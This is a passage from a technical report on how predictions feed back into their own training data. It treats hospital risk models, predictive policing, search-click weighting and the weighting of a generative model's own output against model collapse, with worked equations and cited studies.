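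2. **The system is more complicated than the relationship it predicts.** Suppose the bank's system uses $\hat y = x^2 + x$ instead, and the true outcome is still $y = x + 0.5\hat y$. The records now follow $y = 1.5x + 0.5x^2$. If debts affect default only in a straight line, the curve must come from the prediction, so its effect is 0.5.
3. **The system gives only a few distinct predictions, such as "high risk" and "low risk".** People just above and just below a threshold are almost the same but get different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold must come from the prediction.

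The second condition depends on an assumption that nobody can check from the data, because the records don't show whether a curve comes from the borrowers or from the bank's software. If debts themselves contributed $0.2x^2$ to the outcome, the same calculation would give an effect of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The third condition allows conclusions about people far from the threshold only if the effects of their characteristics and of the prediction are additive.

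Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the conditions on US census data with simulated effects of predictions. When none of the conditions held, including the recorded prediction as an input made forecasts for a new system worse than leaving it out. When any one of them held, the model with that input did as well as a model trained on data from the new system. A small amount of noise was enough, at least with 200,000 records. The errors grew as the new system's predictions moved further from the old ones, so the team recommends small updates. They also urge operators to record every prediction, because the method can't be used without that record. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals and tests for data that predictions have influenced.

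An estimate of $M$ is still not always enough to calculate the causal-share weight, because $M$ compares one prediction with another, while the weight depends on $p_0$, the rate without the system's influence. If every applicant gets a risk score and an interest rate based on it, the records contain no one without a score.

### Thresholds that move

Many hospitals act on a risk score only when it exceeds a threshold, which suits the third condition. But they also update their models and thresholds, so earlier patients' outcomes affect later patients' scores. The usual comparison of people on either side of a threshold assumes that this does not happen.

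*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by calculating the score each patient would have received under the other versions of the model and threshold. It then compares treated and untreated patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. A hospital can only do this if it keeps its old models.

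In one simulation, a clinic referred patients to a heart disease prevention programme if their ten-year risk was above 10%. After 400 patients, it began adjusting the threshold so that 30% of patients would get a referral, and the threshold settled around 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points for patients at the final threshold, with a confidence interval of 19.3 to 28.8. The true effect was 24.7 points.

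*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that such estimates apply only to people right at the threshold. In this simulation, referrals helped patients with a risk of around 25% the most, so a weight based on patients at 18% would be wrong for the high-risk patients whose outcomes the clinic most wants to predict correctly.

### Using natural variation over time

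Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show that outside events can sometimes replace randomization. Their main example is a video platform whose recommendations depend entirely on past data. Let $x_t$ be the hours that someone spends on a type of video in week $t$, and let $u_t$ be how many such videos the platform recommends. They assume that

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t$$
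$$u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

The first equation describes viewing as the sum of habit, the effect of recommendations and an outside shock $\xi_t$, such as a major news event. The second describes how the platform responds to recent viewing and to its own previous recommendations. The aim is to estimate $g$.

Suppose two people each watched five hours of football this week. Last week, one watched five hours and the other fifteen because of a tournament. The platform still recommends more football to the second person, because this week's recommendations depend partly on last week's. If the second person watches more football next week, Cheng and colleagues can attribute the difference to the recommendations.

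That conclusion requires last week's viewing to have no direct effect on next week's. If the second person is a bigger football fan who had little time this week, the method wrongly attributes the effect of that person's taste to the recommendations. The conclusion also requires independent shocks in two consecutive weeks that can move viewing to any level, and a platform that responds to them. If all the relationships are linear, a shock in one week can be enough, provided the researcher observes a longer history.

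The researchers tested the approach on a simulated service with 1,000 items and 2,000 users, who gave an extra star to topics the service had recently recommended to them. For one user and one topic, the true average rating under a recommendation was about 4.76 stars. Two versions of the calculation that used only the previous step gave estimates of 4.74 and 4.68. These results are encouraging because the simulated users remembered the last three recommendations. When the researchers accounted for all three, 4 of the 27 combinations of past ratings had no matching data, so they could not calculate an estimate without filling the gaps.

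### Events that the system prevented

So far we have assumed that the system's influence adds events to the record. If it prevents events instead, $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$ and the weight $p_0/p_1$ is above one, so each event that still occurs also counts for some that the system prevented.

Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, 500 with an infection and 500 with heart failure. Without treatment, 150 in each group would have an emergency. Antibiotics prevent all 150 emergencies in the infection group, but treatment prevents only 50 in the heart failure group. The record contains 100 emergencies instead of 300, so the average weight is 3. Applying that weight gives the correct total but assigns all 300 emergencies to the heart failure group, so its estimated baseline rate is 60% instead of 30%, and the infection group's is zero. Separate weights for each group can't correct the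 infection group's rate, because it has no recorded emergencies to multiply. A model retrained on these records would stop flagging infections, the hazard Liley and colleagues raised for Scotland's SPARRA score.

Two simulation studies with real patient records show how this kind of influence affects retraining. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), the model's mistakes cause deaths. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give only palliative care, and the patient dies. The researchers used 31,269 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They set the model to wrongly flag 20% of survivors. Whenever doctors followed a false alarm, the simulation changed the record from survival to death before the model was retrained.

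When doctors always followed the model, its false alarm rate kept rising with each update. The rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment. In one experiment, the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed about the same while false alarms increased, so a hospital monitoring only the AUC would have missed the problem. A model not updated since 1997 did better than one retrained every year on the altered records.

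The causal-share weight would not have repaired these records. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, about 100 would die regardless and 900 would survive, and the model flags 80 of the 100 and 180 of the 900. If doctors always follow the model, all 260 flagged patients die, and the weight is 80/260, or 0.31. Weighting each of those deaths by 0.31 gives the right total of 80, but the record no longer shows which of the flagged patients could have survived.

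Adam and colleagues tested several ways of discarding records instead. Giving zero weight to every patient the model had flagged worked best, and came close to an ideal correction that removed only the false deaths. Estimating the number of excess deaths and removing that many deaths at random was nearly as good. Removing the deaths the model had been least confident about was worse than removing them at random. The first method may not work as well at other hospitals, because discarding flagged patients improved the AUC on this dataset even without a feedback loop.

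Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, studied prevented outcomes using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In their first experiment, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. The simulation then changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings and saved those patients. They always set the model to catch 90% of deaths, so any decline in its performance would appear mainly as more false alarms.

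When doctors prevented just 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, the next version of the model performed worse. After one retraining, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Averaged over all the retrainings, the share fell from 60% to 48%, and to 41% when doctors prevented half of the predicted deaths. Prevented deaths may not account for all of this damage, because the simulation also turned 1% of correct low-risk predictions into deaths to represent neglect. The results also varied a lot from one retraining to the next.

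Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they gave the model an input showing which patients had received care because of a prediction. In the other, they dropped those patients from the training data. The repairs mostly restored the model's precision in finding deaths, but not the share of survivors it left unflagged. Models tended to rely too heavily on the added input, and dropping patients removed many of the sickest from data that already contained few deaths. Both repairs also require hospitals to record which predictions doctors acted on. Without that record, a hospital might have to drop every patient with a warning.

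A model can also affect the training data of a different model. In another experiment, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the share of survivors the new model left unflagged fell from 63% to 54%. At high rates of prevention, neither repair noticeably helped. The developers of the new model might not know that a repair was needed, because their own model had never been used.

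### Predicting outcomes under each decision

An operator who cannot recover the baseline rate $p_0$ might aim for forecasts that remain accurate after people respond to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies how to find such forecasts when predictions change outcomes but not the characteristics of the people they describe. These forecasts don't require $p_0$, because their target is the outcome with the system's influence included.

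Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object that accuracy of this kind can defeat the purpose of a prediction. If an employment office denies training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and they stay unemployed, the prediction was accurate but the office has failed them. Zezulka and Genin argue that a model should instead predict what would happen under each available decision, such as offering or denying training. Officials who disagree about whom to help could then use the same predictions.

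Their other example is a study in Pittsburgh in which a history of asthma appeared to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which made them more likely to survive. A model that predicted the risk separately for hospital and home treatment would avoid the mistake, but only if the records included some patients with asthma who had been treated at home.

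## What a wrong weight does, and why a right one is hard to find

Every correction so far depends on a number that somebody has to know or estimate, such as the chance of a patrol, the probability that a machine wrote a text, or the baseline rate. If that number is wrong, the weights are wrong too, and a feedback loop can enlarge the error because each round of retraining uses data that the previous round's error shifted.

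### A discount that is slightly off

The following model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result. Two districts, A and B, share the patrols in proportion to their weighted records, which accumulate as in the urn model of Ensign and colleagues. B has $R$ times as much crime as A and currently gets $r$ times as many patrols.

Discoveries in a district grow as its patrol share to the power $g$. If $g$ is 1, doubling the patrols doubles the discoveries, as Ensign and colleagues assume. If $g$ is 0.5, doubling the patrols adds only about 41%, perhaps because the extra officers mostly come across the same crimes. The correction divides the discoveries by the patrol share to the power $c$. Ideally $c$ equals $g$, but the department has to guess. Let $d = g - c$ be the part of the patrols' influence that the correction misses. New weighted records from B and A then arrive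 in the ratio

$$\frac{R\,r^g}{r^c} = R\,r^d$$

The patrols stop shifting when this equals the current patrol ratio $r$, which gives

$$r = R^{1/(1-d)}$$

The table shows the result when B has 1.1 times as much crime as A, and when it has four times as much.

| $d$ | Patrol ratio if $R$ = 1.1 | B's share of patrols | Patrol ratio if $R$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (discount too strong) | 1.05 | 51% | 2 |
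| 0 (correct discount) | 1.1 | 52% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 55% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 72% | about 1 million |
| 1 (no discount, if $g$ = 1) | runaway | 100% | runaway |

A rough discount can therefore stop the runaway and still leave a large error. At $d = 0.9$ and a true ratio of 1.1, the patrols settle, but B gets 72% of them for 52% of the crime. With the same discount and a true ratio of 4, they also settle, but B gets nearly all of them for 80% of the crime.

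Above $d = 1$, all the patrols always end up in one area, and the starting split determines which. At $d = 1.5$ and a true ratio of 1.1, A ends up with all the patrols if B starts with less than about 45% of them, even though B has more crime. The same could happen without a correction if $g$ is above one. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a study by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, suggests one reason: officers may be more alert in neighbourhoods they think of as dangerous.

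An operator may not see the final error for a long time. Near the settling point, the number of records must double to halve the remaining distance if $d$ is 0, quadruple if it is 0.5, and grow about 1,000-fold if it is 0.9. A one-year trial at $d = 0.9$ would probably show a slow drift that looks harmless.

In this model, a discount that is too strong does less damage than one that is too weak. If B has four times as much crime as A, it should get 80% of the patrols. It gets 94% when the discount is too weak ($d$ = 0.5) and 72% when it is too strong ($d$ = −0.5). But this assumes that records accumulate. If the department retrains only on the latest round and starts from the correct ratio of four to one, a $d$ of −1 makes the patrols alternate between an even split and four to one.

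A department could measure $g$ by doubling the patrols in a district on randomly chosen days. If discoveries rise by 40%, $g$ is about 0.49. Without such an experiment, choosing $c$ is circular, as it is for the causal-share weight, because checking the choice requires the true crime rates.

### Where officers actually go

The patrol probabilities come from the software, but officers also answer calls, follow their own hunches and ignore instructions. Suppose the software assigns an officer to district A on 90% of 1,000 days and to district B on 10%, but the officer spends 70% of the days in A and 30% in B. The officer finds a crime on 10% of the days spent in either district, which gives 70 crimes in A and 30 in B. Dividing these counts by the planned shares gives about 78 for A and 300 for B, so B looks almost four times as dangerous as A.

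Location records from patrol cars would solve part of this problem, because the department could weight by where officers actually went. But the reasons for a detour matter too. Suppose residents of B tip off the police on 200 of the 1,000 days, and the officer always responds and finds a crime half the time. On the other 800 days, the officer visits B 100 times and finds a crime on 10% of the visits. The officer therefore makes 110 discoveries in B over 300 days of visits. Weighting each discovery by 1/0.3 gives an estimate of about 367, but an officer in B every day would have found only 180. The weight is too large because the officer was more likely to visit B on days when there was a crime to find.

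It is also unclear how much patrols add to the record. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) summarizes several field experiments. In Pittsburgh, 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. Officers can record a crime without arresting anyone, so the Pittsburgh arrest count does not measure $g$. But the Pittsburgh results suggest that patrols there mainly deterred crime, and discounting discovered crimes does not correct for deterrence.

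### Crimes that are easier to see

Officers notice a street fight or an open drug deal far more easily than tax evasion or business fraud. If one district has more of these visible crimes, each hour of patrol there produces more records for the same amount of crime. Weighting by the chance of a patrol doesn't correct this.

In the illustration above, suppose crimes in A are 20% easier to discover than crimes in B, while B still has 1.1 times as much crime. The apparent ratio of B's crime to A's is then 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. Even with a perfect discount for patrols, A gets 52% of them, the share B should get. If the discount is also too weak, the loop magnifies the difference in visibility like any other difference between the areas. At $d = 0.9$, A gets about 70% of patrols.

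FRA found an extreme version of this in one of its simulations. When residents reported nothing, all the patrols could end up in the neighbourhood with less crime, because crime was more visible there.

### Reports from victims in Bogotá

The policing correction left residents' reports at full weight, on the assumption that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. These reports make up most of the data for many crimes. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%. An error in residents' reports can therefore matter more than an error in the discount on crimes that police discover.

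Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when crime reporting varies. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, conducted by the city's chamber of commerce. In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of a crime, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of those victims told the police.

The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates, then kept only the reported crimes in each district. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of data and had it pick the 50 most dangerous squares of a one-kilometre grid every day for 189 days. These squares cover about 5.7% of the city. The simulation left out patrols and retraining on what they found, so uneven reporting was the only source of bias.

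A PredPol-style model trained on all crimes picked about the right number of hot spots in every district. When trained on reported crimes, it shifted hot spots from places where people seldom call the police to places where they often do. Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, got 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% reported, got 126.1%. A square in the Rafael Uribe Uribe district needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A simple moving average of past crimes led to similar errors, so the errors came from the data rather than the model.

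An obvious repair is to divide each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This is inverse-probability weighting with reports in place of patrols. Akpinar and colleagues tried this with the exact rates, which a real police force would not know. The number of hot spots in each district came closer to the truth, but the model often picked the wrong squares. In Usaquén, it now flagged squares with visibly less crime than a model trained on all crimes would have required to flag them.

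Dividing a square's reported crimes by its district's average reporting rate also magnifies chance differences between squares. If a square has ten crimes and a reporting rate of 13%, there is a 25% chance that none are reported, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 13% chance that three or more are reported, which gives an estimate of at least 23. Hot-spot software picks the squares with the highest estimates, so it favours those that had unusually many reports by luck. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need reporting rates for individual squares, which would take hundreds of separate surveys.

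Surveys like this one also record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened. Reporting rates don't follow a simple pattern that a department could guess. Usaquén, which has the lowest rate, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts. American studies have found that poorer neighbourhoods report fewer simple assaults, but not fewer robberies.

### When the software exaggerates differences

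Weights correct the training data, but the software may still turn a small difference in the data into a large difference in patrols. FRA simulated this with two neighbourhoods that had the same amount of crime. The police started with 20% of their patrols in one and 80% in the other, and a visit made them five times as likely to detect a crime.

When patrols followed each neighbourhood's share of the records, the split stayed at 20% and 80%, much as the uncorrected urn with equal crime rates keeps its starting shares on average. FRA then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method for sorting cases into categories. After about 40 weeks, the second neighbourhood had all the patrols.

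The runaway happened even when the patrols started out equal. Of ten such runs, five ended with all the patrols in one neighbourhood and five with all of them in the other. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one, so a police force that tried the software for a year could easily see nothing wrong.

The illustration can include this kind of exaggeration. Suppose the software sets the patrol ratio to the ratio of weighted records raised to a power $h$. The patrols then settle at

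$$r = R^{h/(1-dh)}$$

and run away once $dh$ reaches one. If the software squares the ratio, so that $h$ is 2, a discount with $d = 0.5$ no longer prevents the runaway. Even with the correct discount, a true ratio of 1.1 becomes a patrol ratio of 1.21. A department therefore can't judge a weight without knowing how the software turns predictions into patrols.

FRA's other simulation applied an earthquake-style model to 25 neighbourhoods and concentrated patrols on the highest-ranked ones. In one run, actual crime was the same in every neighbourhood, but the old records showed 50% more crime in five of them. After a year, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the rest. In another run, crime did differ between neighbourhoods and the old records were accurate, but within a year the model still overestimated crime in the highest-ranked neighbourhoods. Correcting the historical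 data alone would not have prevented this.

FRA concluded that measures with a single focus, such as removing bias from historical records, did not seem very effective. It had some success with regularization, a mathematical penalty that discourages extreme predictions, but too strong a penalty makes the predictions useless, so someone again has to choose a number. FRA thought the most promising approach was to combine regularization, the discount that Ensign and colleagues proposed, and efforts to get more victims to report crimes. These findings are based on artificial data and fully automatic patrol decisions, and FRA stresses that people in a real police force would question the system's results.

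Researchers disagree about how much of the feedback loop comes from the algorithm. Chapman, Ugwudike and colleagues (2022), in *A data-driven analysis of the interplay between criminological theory and predictive policing*, report that current algorithms create biased feedback loops even when the crime data are completely random. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that police in that experiment visited only the ten highest-ranked areas, so the limited number of patrols could have created the hot spots whatever the algorithm.

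In a simulation of Baltimore by Semsar and colleagues, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over 300 days than traditional hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster. When the simulation used all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the feedback loop tended to send more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. A department therefore can't copy its discount from another city, or even assume that the bias runs in the same direction.

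### Estimating whether anyone looked at a search result

People click on the first search result partly because it is good and partly because it is first. A search engine that trains on clicks without a correction learns to keep its old top results at the top. The usual correction for this selection effect weights each click by one divided by the chance that the user looked at that position. The log records each result's position but not whether anyone looked at it, so the engineers have to estimate that chance.

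One method relies on pages that have appeared in different positions for the same search. If a page gets clicks 10% of the time in first place and 4% of the time in third place, users are presumably 40% as likely to look at third place. A click there gets a weight of 2.5. The method assumes that a click requires two independent things, that the user looks at the result and finds it relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{looked at position}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

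Engineers can't separate the two factors for a page that always appears in the same place, however many clicks they record. If 10% of users click on it, half of all users may have looked at it and 20% of those found it relevant, or 20% may have looked and half of those found it relevant.

Most tests of these weights used simulated clicks, where the assumptions hold because the researchers built them in. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested them on real data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The researchers trained ranking models on about 1.8 million search sessions and checked the rankings against experts' ratings for 6,985 searches. Four ways of estimating how often users looked at each position gave similar answers, so users clearly favoured the top results and the estimates were plausible.

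The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks, but did not consistently make them better at ranking. The ranking score adds up the experts' ratings of the first ten results and counts higher positions more. With features from the researchers' own language model, one correction raised this score from 7.84 to 7.89. Changing how the model calculated its training error, without any correction for position, raised it to 8.23. Using weights while training a language model from scratch lowered the score from 8.48 to 7.45. A keyword-matching formula from the 1990s scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks.

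This could mean that the weights were wrong. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the formula allows, and Baidu's existing ranking was already good, which made position and relevance hard to separate. The test may also be at fault, because the experts rated many pages unlike those in the click data and may not value the same things as users. Better click prediction suggests that the weights captured something real, so the Baidu result is weaker evidence against weighting than the ranking scores alone imply. Hager and colleagues also limit their conclusion to this one dataset.

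Later work on the same data found small gains at best from correcting for position alone. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024) tested a model with one part for relevance and another for position. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.375, compared with 0.366 without a correction. Two proposed remedies for the overlap between position and relevance lowered the score to 0.369 and 0.366. A model trained on expert ratings scored 0.539, although it had far fewer examples.

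Richer descriptions of user behaviour have helped a little more. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found that only about 1.2% of the Baidu sessions with clicks had more than two. People often stop once they have found what they need, so a missing click lower down is weak evidence about that result. In their test, weights based only on position did no better than no weights. Adding a second weight for how likely users were to click on anything in that list raised the ranking score from 0.495 to 0.502. The gain is statistically significant but small for the amount of extra modelling.

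An average chance of looking also hides differences between people. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) studied 5,168 users of a commercial search engine and found that some looked mainly at the first result while others read much further down. Separate weights for each user gave better rankings than the other methods it tested. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) adds that most methods reduce all user behaviour to a single probability, which makes it hard to correct several biases together, such as a preference for the top position and trust in the search engine's judgement.

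Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when it is possible to infer relevance from clicks. The same page or similar pages must appear in different positions, and the positions must form a chain in which each one shares pages with another. If the model also describes users correctly, the quality of the existing search engine doesn't matter. If the model is wrong, a search engine that always puts certain pages in certain positions can make the error much worse.

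Their simulations confirmed this. Weighting each record by one divided by the chance that the page appeared in that position reduced the extra error when the engine sometimes shuffled its results, and had no effect otherwise. The weights did not remove the error that came from describing users wrongly, so the researchers recommend improving the model before adding weights.

### Delayed effects and other systems

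A weight based only on today's patrol is right only if yesterday's patrol no longer matters. If a patrol deters crime for a week, today's records depend on all seven days. With a 10% chance of a patrol each day, the chance of patrols only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday is about 0.0007, so records that follow such a week would need a weight of about 1,500. Weights quickly become too large to use as they account for a longer history, as they do for whole listening sessions on a music service.

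Some effects take much longer to appear. Akpinar and colleagues cite research finding that people are less likely to report crimes after the police have stopped them. After a widely publicized case of police violence in Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods in particular made far fewer reports. Heavy patrols this year could therefore reduce reports next year, and the software's estimate of crime would fall even if crime had not.

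Recorded crime can also rise when actual crime does not. If a district has 1,000 burglaries a year and a reform raises the reporting rate from 20% to 30%, recorded burglaries rise from 200 to 300. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, keeps actual and reported crime separate for this reason. In the simulation, hot-spot patrols can also push crime into neighbouring areas. A district's records can then depend on patrols elsewhere, and a weight based only on the district's own patrols would not correct for that.

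Errors also arise when several systems act on the same people. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examines how unequal enforcement carries over into the risk scores courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose 40% of the people released in each of two districts reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in the heavily patrolled district and a quarter in the other. A score trained on new arrests puts the risk at 20% in the first district and 10% in the second.

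Even if the police department has discounted its own records perfectly, that does not help the court, because the court's data do not include the chance of a patrol. The developers of a hospital's death-prediction model are in a similar position if doctors already use another model to prevent kidney injuries. In both cases, the weights would have to come from an organization that may not have kept the probabilities and has no obligation to share them.

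### Correct the records, or stop using them

Some researchers think these obstacles call for better estimates. The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, has argued that researchers should work out how to "detect and correct for biases in police data" instead of rejecting the data. In one of his experiments, which Semsar and colleagues describe, he removed or added between 2% and 20% of recorded crimes to simulate officers downplaying or exaggerating incidents. Only substantial removals changed the model's parameters noticeably, while adding 10% was enough to do so. Small recording errors may do little harm in a single round of training, but the experiment doesn't show their effect after many rounds of patrols and retraining.

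*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* tries to model the missing crimes by building under-reporting into the prediction itself. But it can't distinguish unreported crimes from reported crimes that the police did not record, because local forces almost never provide that information. The distinction matters for the weights because crimes can go missing for different reasons in different communities. The paper cites a study of Kensington in which police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all.

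*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting with that of similar areas and flags the areas that stand out. The paper warns that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime, so an auditor can use it to decide where to look but not to choose a weight.

Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, doubt that correction is possible in many places. They examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive systems. Secrecy about the software kept them from measuring how much those data had affected the predictions.

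Richardson and colleagues describe police manipulating their own data, which is a different problem from a biased sample. Officers in New York planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, and commanders talked victims out of filing complaints to keep serious crime figures low. Richardson and colleagues argue that several such distortions can affect the same data at once, which makes it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to separate good records from bad ones. They want the public to be able to assess predictive systems and reject them.

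Inverse-probability weighting does not correct for false records, because it assumes that every record is true and only the number of records is wrong. If an officer plants drugs on someone in a district with a 10% chance of a patrol, the false arrest gets a weight of 10, so it counts more than a genuine arrest in a heavily patrolled district.

Akpinar and colleagues are also sceptical. They see no clear reason to think that correcting victims' reports will be easier than correcting arrest data, where earlier efforts failed. But their own results leave room for a limited use, because rescaling reduced the errors between districts even though it picked the wrong squares within them. A force that divides its officers among large districts, and has a good survey of crime in each, has a better case for correcting its reports than one that uses those reports to choose individual streets. Neither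 force has a good case for using records from a period when its officers were inventing or suppressing them.

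## How much weight a generative model's own output should get

Once a filter has recognized a text as a model's own output, the best weight for it depends on whether the developers still have the real data used to train earlier versions of the model. If they do, simple theory favours a weight of zero. Otherwise, the model's output may be the only remaining source of information about those data, and giving it zero weight wastes that information.

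### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the deterioration of a generative model when developers repeatedly train new versions on the output of old ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and uniform.

Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose 1% of sentences contain a rare construction, and each version of a model learns from 100 sentences written by the previous version. There is a 37% chance that none of those 100 sentences contains the construction. If none does, a model that reproduces only what is in its data will never use the construction again.

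Averages drift as well. If each version estimates an average from the same number of records generated by the last version, its estimate keeps that version's error and adds a new one. After 100 rounds, the squared error is on average 101 times the starting error. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that a simple statistical model of language always collapses if it trains only on generated text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) works out how fast the amount of data would have to grow each round to prevent collapse.

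### The best weight in the simplest case

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, studied what happens when new real data arrive in every round but the old real data are gone. In their simplest case, developers estimate an average, such as the mean height of a population. Each round they have $n$ new real measurements and $n$ measurements generated by the previous model. If the real data get a share $w$ of the total weight, the new estimate is

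$$\hat\mu_t = w\,\bar x_t + (1-w)\,\tilde x_t$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the average of the real measurements and $\tilde x_t$ is the average of the generated ones.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single measurement and $V_t$ the expected squared error of the estimate in round $t$. The real average has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. The generated average has the same random scatter, but around the previous estimate instead of the truth, so its error is $V_{t-1} + \sigma^2/n$. The two errors are independent, which gives

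$$V_t = w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\left(V_{t-1} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

In the long run the error stops changing. Setting $V_t = V_{t-1} = V$ and solving gives

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{2w-w^2}$$

An estimate from the latest real data alone has an error of $\sigma^2/n$, so mixing helps when the second fraction is below 1. Setting that fraction's derivative to zero gives $w^2 + w = 1$, and the positive solution is $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, or about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

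| Real data's share of the weight | Long-run squared error, relative to the latest real data alone |
|---|---|
| 1 (discard generated data) | 1.00 |
| 0.618 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 |

Mixing the model's own output with real data works better than discarding that output, as long as the real data get more than a third of the weight. Below that, the errors carried over from earlier rounds outweigh the benefit of mixing. With the best weight, the error is within 2% of its long-run value after two retrainings.

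### What the generated data add

Generated data help here because the previous estimate used the previous round's real data, and the model's output retains some of that information. With $w = 0.618$, the current estimate gets 62% of its weight from this round's real data, 24% from the last round's, 9% from the round before, and the rest from older rounds. The drawback is that each round of generation adds random scatter.

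Generating more data reduces that scatter. If there are $k$ real records for every generated one, the best share for the real data is

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}$$

The same number is also the best weight for each generated record when each real record has weight one. It equals the long-run error divided by the error from using only the latest real data.

| Generated records per real record | Best weight for each generated record, and resulting error | Error if every record has weight one |
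|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The weight given to generated records hardly matters when they are scarce. When they dominate, ordinary training on the pooled data can never cut the error by more than half, while training with the right weight keeps reducing it.

He, Xu and Cheng found the same formula for a broad family of regression models and for estimating a whole distribution. They also tested it on census records of 48,842 people, treating a model fitted to the full dataset as the truth. In each of 100 rounds, they used 500 real and 500 generated records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The error was smallest when the real data got close to 62% of the weight.

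### If the old real data are still there

He, Xu and Cheng's argument for mixing real and generated data depends on losing the old real data. They mention privacy rules such as California's, which can limit how long a company keeps personal information. A developer who can keep every real record should do so and give the generated data zero weight, because they then contain nothing about the population that the real data lack. After ten rounds, the squared error from using all the real data is a tenth of the error from one round, and it continues to fall. With the golden-ratio weight, the error stays at 0.62 times the one-round error indefinitely.

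Developers can sometimes keep a good summary of the old data instead of the data itself. To estimate an average, they only need to save the running average and the number of records behind it. Generated data can also serve as the summary. If there is enough of it, and developers adjust its weight to the planned number of rounds, the error falls almost as fast as if they had kept all the real data.

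Sometimes no new real data arrive, and developers reuse the original set in every round. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, show that the part of the error that depends on the weight is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{w(2-w)}$$

This part of the error is smallest at $w = 1$, so the generated data should get no weight. Giving the real data a share of 0.618 makes it 17% larger than discarding the generated data would, and equal shares make it 33% larger. All the information in the generated data came from records the developers already have.

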